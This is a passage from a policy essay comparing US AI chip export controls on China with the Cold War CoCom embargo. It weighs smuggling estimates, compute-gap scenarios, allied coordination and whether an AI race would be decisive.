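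Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it stands to gain from the policy it recommends. A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes the leader can keep its gains. Rivals might steal the leader's model weights, copy its methods or train their own models on its models' answers, and each would shorten the lead without extra chips. Rhodium Group describes two views of self-improvement: it might give the frontrunner a decisive lead, or its effects might arrive gradually. No company had reached full self-improvement by December 2026, so there was no direct evidence on which view was right.

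### The case against: Chinese self-reliance

Opponents of stricter controls argue that the restrictions push China to build an industry that no longer needs American chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration. In July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

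This argument has some merit, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in it. AI developers write their software for particular chips, and switching to another company's chips is slow and expensive. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. Each developer who switches to Huawei gives it revenue and reports of faults to fix. If China remained dependent on American chips, the United States could also threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis.

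The H200's reception in China counts against the argument. When the United States offered the chip, the Chinese government restricted imports to protect its own industry. James concluded in August 2026 that Chinese chips had already cornered the market and that the H200 had arrived too late. Four years of controls may have convinced Chinese leaders that they could not rely on American suppliers, and an unrestricted market might have kept them dependent. But China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, and by 2026 American permission to sell was not enough to restore Nvidia's position.

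### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Over the following winter and spring, BIS approved 879,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, more than four times as many, and an H200 is also faster than Huawei's 2025 chips. Chinese production has grown since then, but the comparison shows how much licensing decisions could affect China's total supply of AI chips.

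The best Chinese models are closer to the American ones than you would expect from these figures. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The article cites export controls, the state of China's chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

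By a rough calculation, Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the gap in compute would suggest. Rhodium Group projects that American compute will be six or seven times China's in 2027 unless enforcement becomes much stricter. If each country's compute doubled every year, China would be about 2.6 years behind with a sixth of the American total (because 2 to the power of 2.6 is about 6). A nine-month lag in models is less than a third of that.

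Several factors probably explain this. A laboratory can concentrate its chips on one large training run. Chinese researchers can also read American papers, distil American models and design models that need less computing. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. A shortage of chips may therefore limit how many people and businesses can use Chinese models, and how many experiments Chinese researchers can run, before it affects the quality of the best Chinese model.

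None of this measures the effect of the controls because, as with CoCom, nobody knows what would have happened under free trade. Today's Chinese models also don't show what well-enforced controls would do, because their developers could rent chips abroad until November 2026 and could also buy smuggled ones.

### How many chips did smugglers deliver?

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A data centre needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each recent Nvidia chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, so this would be between 750,000 and a million chips, about as many as BIS approved for legal sale.

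Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships its servers, while China records where its imports were made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

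The mismatch alone proves little, because ordinary servers can legally take the same route. Prices are stronger evidence, since the average server arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a machine full of AI chips and far too much for an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. Such servers usually hold eight AI chips each, which would make 220,000 chips, or about a quarter of the number implied by the 1.5 gigawatts. The public figures are compatible with the larger estimate because they cover only one year and only some routes, but the rest of that estimate depends on private sources. SemiAnalysis also sells detailed versions of these data. Even 220,000 chips, however, would exceed Kessler's estimate of Huawei's entire output in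 2025.

### Rhodium's compute-gap scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms, including compute they rent, under two American policies. In the first, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American AI chips through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the government strictly enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 also depend on how quickly China expands its chip production.

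| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised rental | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027 China would have about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States under the first policy and 8 per cent under the second. Neither scenario describes 2026 very well, because both require the government to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

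If the argument about self-reliance is completely right, Chinese production grows quickly under strict enforcement but slowly if American compute is available. In that case, the table shows a fivefold gap in 2030 either way, but a much larger gap in 2027 under strict enforcement. On these estimates, controls do not shrink the American lead before 2030, even if they are the whole reason for China's success in making chips.

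After 2030 the comparison might favour the other side, because a fast-growing Chinese industry would keep growing. The two five-fold gaps also differ in kind, because the United States could cut off rented chips in a crisis but could do little about chips that China made itself.

Under strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 ranges from five to 17 times, depending on how fast China produces its own chips. That speed depends heavily on foreign chipmaking machines, so by the end of the decade Dutch and Japanese decisions about equipment could matter more than American decisions about which chips to sell.

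## Where the precedent holds and where it fails

The American chip controls ran into most of CoCom's problems within four years. Biden administration officials had promised a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a high fence, but the controls soon expanded. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno write that the United States extended its licensing requirements to another 43 countries in October 2023 and added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls in December 2024. A former Biden official told them that keeping the yard small was a daily struggle against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies.

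Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons for this growth, all of which also applied to CoCom. The rival's civilian industry supplies its military, so almost any advanced technology looks strategic. Officials turn to the controls in a crisis, as when Washington listed six Chinese aerospace firms after a spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. And politicians gain by looking tougher on the rival than their opponents do. But CoCom's list also shrank by more than half between 1952 and 1958, after the allies pushed back. American policy has moved in both directions too. The Trump administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China ten months before it restricted the renting of chips abroad.

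Smugglers' methods have changed little since Richard Müller used dozens of companies to get computers to Moscow. Lind and Mastanduno cite a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, in which American officials said that Chinese and Russian buyers could set up a shell company in days. It may take years to uncover what the company does.

Performance limits still go out of date. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 was just over the limit the United States set in 2022. The B200, announced in 2024, is rated about seven times as high as the A100, so the best chips doubled in performance about every year and a half. By January 2026 BIS was willing to consider licences for chips at more than four times the original limit. CoCom's members had raised their limits on computers in much the same way.

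The United States also claims jurisdiction over its allies' exports, as it did then, and they still resent it. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit equipment sales only "under significant duress". The claim is harder to escape than it was in 1982, when the builders of the Siberian pipeline could replace General Electric's rotors with French ones. Hardly any factory today can make a chip without American tools or design software.

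### How the conditions differ

| | CoCom and the Soviet bloc | Chip controls and China | Effect on the controls today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Poor in most civilian industries | Strong, with a large home market | Stronger at first, weaker later |
| Trade | At most 10 per cent of members' trade | Largest trading partner of several suppliers | Weaker |
| Shared threat | Soviet forces close to most members | Views vary widely | Weaker |
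| Coordination | Standing committee, unanimous decisions | Separate talks with each government | Leakier, but quicker to change |
| Suppliers | Often firms in several countries | One or a few firms for key machines | Stronger |
| Remote use | Not a practical route | Chinese firms rent chips abroad | Weaker, unless governments police it |
| Quantity | One machine could matter | Tens of thousands of chips for one leading model | Stronger against AI companies, not against small military users |

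### China's skills and its home market

Soviet organisations often could not use what they bought. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, cites a 1975 survey in which 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Chinese firms, by contrast, absorbed foreign know-how in solar power and batteries so well that China now accounts for about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 per cent of its lithium-ion batteries. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made advanced chips on older Dutch machines, though many of them are faulty.

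A target country's technical ability should make chip controls more effective in the short run, although Lind and Mastanduno see it as a reason to expect them to fail. A country that would have used the chips immediately loses more by not getting them. The Soviet Union lost little when the West withheld a machine that would have stood idle. But a capable country also builds substitutes sooner, so the delay ends earlier.

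China's home market should shorten the delay further. East Germany's one-megabit memory chip cost about 100 times as much as a Western one and had few buyers. Huawei can sell an imperfect AI chip to some of the world's largest internet companies and spend the revenue on a better one. Each American restriction leaves it with more customers. Galeev and Sastry add that China can hire engineers from ASML and TSMC, whereas the Soviet Union could rarely attract foreign specialists.

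Supporters of the controls reply that it is harder to catch up in AI chips than in solar cells. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei will make four million AI chips in 2027, five times as many as in 2025. It calculates that these would still supply only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output, down from 5 per cent in 2025, because Nvidia is improving its chips and selling more of them. In June 2026 David Feith told the Senate, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

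These figures are good evidence that China will remain short of compute for years. They are weaker evidence about how capable the best Chinese models will be, because training one model does not require half of Nvidia's worldwide output.

### Trade and retaliation

Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about a tenth of CoCom members' total trade. But China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which supply chips or the equipment and materials to make them. The chairman of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, said "we won't be able to recover" from losing the Chinese market.

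The Soviet Union also had few ways to retaliate, whereas China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and other minerals that electronics firms need. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) reports that China announced sanctions on 40 Japanese firms on 24 February 2026, withholding key materials from some and scrutinising others. Japan's partners responded with statements of concern.

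China has used this leverage on Washington too, as in the 2025 bargain over rare earths and Nvidia's H20. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* criticises both governments for using export controls that year merely as bargaining tools. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in 1982 under pressure from allies, whereas the pressure in 2025 came from the country the controls were aimed at.

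### Allies without a committee

Most of CoCom's members also belonged to NATO, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the Soviet threat. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. South Korea and Taiwan have reason to fear China's military, but Lind and Mastanduno think they also fear Chinese economic retaliation and being drawn into a war between China and the United States. Japan is closest to the American view, yet its export rules avoid naming China.

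The SAIS Observer, a student publication at Johns Hopkins University, argues that American economic power also held CoCom together. The American share of world output has fallen from nearly 40 per cent in 1960 to less than 26 per cent, so the United States has less to offer governments that give up Chinese trade. But CoCom long outlasted American aid, so the shared fear of the Soviet Union probably mattered more, and that fear is harder to recreate.

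American inconsistency adds to the problem. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their industries around American policy, which it calls "inconsistent and mercurial". If Washington asks the Dutch to stop ASML's sales to China, a Dutch official could fairly ask why Nvidia may sell the H200 there. Europeans made the same complaint in 1982 about American grain sales to the Soviet Union.

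CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. In 2022, by contrast, the United States announced its rules on chipmaking equipment months before the Netherlands and Japan agreed to theirs, and Chinese firms used the time to stockpile deep ultraviolet machines. A standing committee might have prevented this, but only if its members had agreed quickly and in secret. CoCom did keep secrets, but its unanimity rule made it slow. AI chips change so fast that lacking such a committee is a smaller disadvantage than it first appears.

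### Suppliers, rented chips and large numbers

Soviet buyers refused by one supplier could often find another. When Toshiba Machine first declined to sell milling machines, a French rival apparently took the order. China has no alternative supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines because only ASML makes them. Each machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it. An embargo on these machines depends on one government, and it has held so far.

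This concentration also gives the suppliers some control over equipment they have already sold. Early in Trump's second term, American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron from servicing machines in China. Soviet plants had trouble keeping smuggled equipment running. Chinese engineers are better at making their own parts than Soviet engineers were, but a modern lithography machine is far more complex than anything the Soviets smuggled.

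Renting chips has no real Cold War counterpart. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre. But the data centre's owner can record who uses the chips and cut off a customer in minutes, which is a much better safeguard than the technicians Control Data offered to send with the Cyber 76. Renting therefore weakens the controls unless someone monitors the customers, in which case it could strengthen them.

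Small leaks are also less harmful because AI requires so many chips. The CIA's 1986 estimate implied that a single Cray-1 would have raised Soviet scientific computing capacity by at least a tenth. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and one leading model could require millions by 2030. A shipment of 1,000 smuggled chips would be 4 per cent of the first total and less than 0.1 per cent of the second. But large leaks still matter, and if the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, smugglers have delivered enough chips to train several leading models.

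The advantage disappears when the buyer is a weapons laboratory. China's Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons, did not need tens of thousands of chips. It obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips, some of types sold openly online, despite being on the American blacklist. RealClearMarkets' *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article against broad controls, argues that many military uses of AI depend less on the hardware used to train the largest models. If so, chip controls can do more to slow China's leading AI companies than to serve CoCom's purpose of keeping particular capabilities from an adversary's armed forces.

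### Two reasons to want delay

Some supporters of chip controls share the CoCom members' goal of military denial. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), for example, wants to keep AI hardware from the People's Liberation Army, raise China's costs and slow its progress. This goal is worth pursuing for as long as the rivalry lasts.

*Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a different strategy, in which the United States sets China back as far as possible while trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If reaching AGI first brings a lasting advantage, the race is decisive.

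### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose controls begin in 2027 and keep a rival one year further behind than it would otherwise be. They work for six years, until the end of 2032, when the rival's own factories have made up the loss.

Under military denial, keeping a rival one year behind is worth 10 points for every calendar year the lag lasts. Six years of that lag are worth 60 points, whatever the rival intends to do with the technology.

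In a decisive race, only the size of the lead when the leading country reaches the critical capability matters. Suppose the country needs a lead of at least 12 months to secure a lasting advantage, which is worth 1,000 points, and would have a lead of six months without controls. The controls are worth 1,000 points if they extend the lead to at least 12 months, and nothing otherwise.

| What happens | Lead at the critical moment | Value under denial | Value under a decisive race |
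|---|---|---|---|
| The capability arrives in 2029 | 18 months | 60 | 1,000 |
| The capability arrives in 2035 | 6 months | 60 | 0 |
| It arrives in 2029, but leaks cut the added delay to three months | 9 months | 15 | 0 |
| It arrives in 2029, and the rival would have been two years behind anyway | 36 months | 60 | 0 |

An embargo becomes less useful in proportion to how much leaks through, so a leaky one still has some value. But in a race, a leak may do no harm or may make the leader lose, depending on how close the race is.

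Nobody knows when such a capability might arrive, which makes the contrast less sharp. If it were equally likely to arrive in any of the 20 years from 2027 to 2046, each year of working controls would have a one-in-twenty chance of being the year it arrived. Each would then be worth 50 points on average, and six would be worth 300. A government this unsure should value steady delay much as CoCom's members did. The two aims call for different policies mainly when officials are confident about the timing.

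### How the timing changes the policy

Many of the people arguing about chip controls are confident about when AI will transform the world, but they disagree about the timing. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats this as the basic disagreement, with some expecting the change within two or three years and others within a decade or more. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* reports on a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman. They thought that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is achievable, other countries would find it hard to imitate quickly. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

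Strict controls may delay China more now but less later, by pushing it to build its own industry. Under a policy of denial, the early gain and the later loss are roughly equal if a year of delay matters as much in 2036 as in 2028. The tradeoff is very favorable if the race will end by 2029 and very unfavorable if it will end in 2036. The Marshall Plan officials who saw merit in a broad embargo only if war was imminent reasoned the same way.

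The timing also affects how much weight to give Lind and Mastanduno, who observe that controls on a chokepoint work best before the target has had time to adapt. Their warnings about growing lists, leaks and quarrelling allies concern a contest that lasts decades. Someone who expects the race to end in two years could accept all these warnings and still want the strictest possible controls, but could not cite CoCom as evidence that they work, because CoCom's members never tried to win a contest that quickly.

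The Cold War evidence is also less precise than a race requires. What is known about Soviet computing is consistent with a delay of anywhere from one to five years. If the goal is denial, any delay in that range is worth having. But if the leader in a race needs to gain six months by a particular date, an average delay over several decades is a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

It is also far from certain that any realistic lead would be decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, asks which capabilities the United States would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a better model would outweigh China's strengths in manufacturing, energy and engineering. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and that lead did not settle the rivalry. Those who believe an AI race would be decisive can reply that AI may help to build better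 AI, whereas a bomb does not help to design the next bomb. This difference is real, but its effect has not yet been tested.

### If China is not racing

If China wants to spread useful AI through its factories, hospitals and armed forces rather than reach superintelligence first, the United States would win the race to superintelligence without controls, much as it does in the example when the rival is two years behind anyway. The controls would still reduce US export sales, strain relations with allies and might lead to the loss of access to rare earths. Their value for denial would not change, because worse AI would leave the Chinese military weaker whatever China's leaders hoped to gain from the technology.

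Sullivan and Feldman assume that China is racing at full speed, but Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers. That makes more sense in a long contest, since a government that expected the race to end within a couple of years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Chinese companies seem to be in more of a hurry. Sellers have applied to ship them millions of American chips, though a company might want chips to serve its customers and have no interest in superintelligence.

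China might also start racing later. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so a country that begins with little compute cannot change course quickly. Controls could therefore serve as insurance even if China is not racing now.

But controls could also cause that change of mind. The Jamestown Foundation argues that US restrictions on exports of oil, chemicals and aircraft parts to Japan before 1941 played a critical role in creating the conditions for the attack on Pearl Harbor. CoCom provoked nothing comparable, perhaps because the Soviet Union could supply most of its own needs and falling a few more years behind in computers did not threaten its survival. Chinese leaders who believed that the United States was months away from permanent dominance would have much more reason to take risks.

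In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, offers a third reason to delay China. He wants AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He also asked Washington in the essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In the example's terms, a country that leads by 18 months and needs a lead of only 12 can spend the other six on safety.

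This makes China's intentions even more important. If China is not racing, American companies could slow down without any controls. If it is, the controls might give them more time but could also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, which suggests that Chinese officials did not see the proposal as an offer to cooperate.

### What different writers conclude from CoCom

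Lind and Mastanduno advise Washington to keep the controls few, expect them to weaken and avoid imposing them on allies. They also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their main example is DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model rivalled American ones despite being trained on fewer and less advanced chips.

DeepSeek's success is little evidence of what stricter limits would do, because it used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The claim that China is getting the chips it needs is also in tension with the claim that a shortage of chips is forcing it to innovate. Both can be partly true, but the more chips reach China, the less scarcity can explain its innovation. Engineers who have learned to make do with fewer chips would presumably do even better with more.

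Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favourably, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". From its failures they conclude that controls need allied enforcement and a way to track goods after sale. They support a registry of AI chips because BIS does not know where exported chips are. A registry would help to find chips moved to China illegally, but it would not have stopped Megaspeed from lawfully renting out chips in Malaysia, because the location of those chips was not the problem. Galeev and Sastry also need more support for their verdict that CoCom worked, since much of their evidence concerns smuggling and Soviet ministries bidding against one another.

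AFSA's article suggests that the best indirect evidence for the controls is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. The lobbying shows that the embargo was a burden, which few people dispute, but it doesn't show how many years of delay the embargo caused, since a government may lobby against anything that costs it money or damages its prestige.

In 2026 several CSIS writers argued that controls were not enough on their own. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that they can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends targeted restrictions and sustained investment in research. Bucy's task force had said much the same fifty years earlier. This is sound advice for a long rivalry. Supporters of a decisive race would reply that a short delay at the right moment could produce lasting leadership,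 and that the United States can use both controls and investment.

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that leakage mattered little when the United States had no close technological competitor but can matter a lot now. He is probably right about know-how, since one stolen design can be very useful to an able chipmaker. But leaked hardware mattered more during the Cold War, because one smuggled computer could do far more for a Soviet laboratory than one smuggled chip can do for Alibaba. Reinsch compares the contest to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and he recommends running faster. The comparison assumes a long race, which supporters of strict controls dispute.

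CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* draws on a more recent precedent. In the early 2000s American officials tried to restrict China's access to fast processors and talked of keeping it "two generations behind". The restrictions were hard to enforce because the processors sold in such large numbers, and they led China to try harder to build its own chip industry. This is a closer parallel than CoCom in some respects, since the target was China and the goods were chips. However, despite its efforts, China still cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity more than two decades later.

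The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) focuses on the exporter. It compares the Chinese market to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which its owner finds almost impossible to take off, and describes how Jensen Huang courted governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep selling there until he resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026. Cold War exporters faced a similar temptation, and Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules to win Soviet business. But governments need controls because firms are eager to sell, so that eagerness does not show that controls must fail.

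### Proposals for a new CoCom

In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein proposed a successor they called "CoCom's daughter". They pointed out that Russia can block changes in Wassenaar and that many allied governments had no legal power to restrict goods outside the existing international lists. In responding to the invasion, those governments had shown that they could change their laws when they wanted to.

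A core group of technologically advanced democracies would agree on which goods, users and uses to control. Members would commit more staff to enforcement, and in return would trade more freely with one another and be exempt from most American extraterritorial rules. The exemptions that BIS gave chipmaking equipment makers in allied countries in December 2024 were a version of this bargain.

Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal body because they expect it to force governments to choose openly between the United States and China. Even CoCom's founders avoided such an open choice by keeping the organization secret. South Korea might refuse to join, and Washington would then have to decide whether to punish it. They also object to the proposed scope, which includes human rights and supply-chain security as well as military technology. CoCom's members quarrelled most when the United States used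 export controls for purposes the others had not accepted, and a body with several purposes from the start would give its members more to disagree about.

In *COCOM 2.0*, Bhandari (2024) suggests letting chip companies attend meetings as observers, so that governments hear their objections before issuing new rules. He admits that consultation would be slow and that Chinese firms would stockpile in the meantime. Having companies present would make the stockpiling worse, because they would learn of coming restrictions while they could still sell. CoCom's members already suspected one another of showing confidential applications to rival firms.

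A smaller body would avoid some of these problems. The objection that governments would refuse to choose sides is strongest for a large organisation that covers many industries. Chipmaking equipment comes mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which have already agreed on some limits. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, urge Washington to get its partners to focus on the equipment that matters to China's military ambitions. The three governments could announce new limits on the same day, so that Chinese firms would not have months to stockpile equipment as they did in 2022 and 2023. They would still have to agree on whether to keep the Chinese military behind for decades or to slow all of China's AI development for the next few years. The Dutch and Japanese governments have more reason to accept the narrower,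 military aim, because their companies would lose fewer sales.
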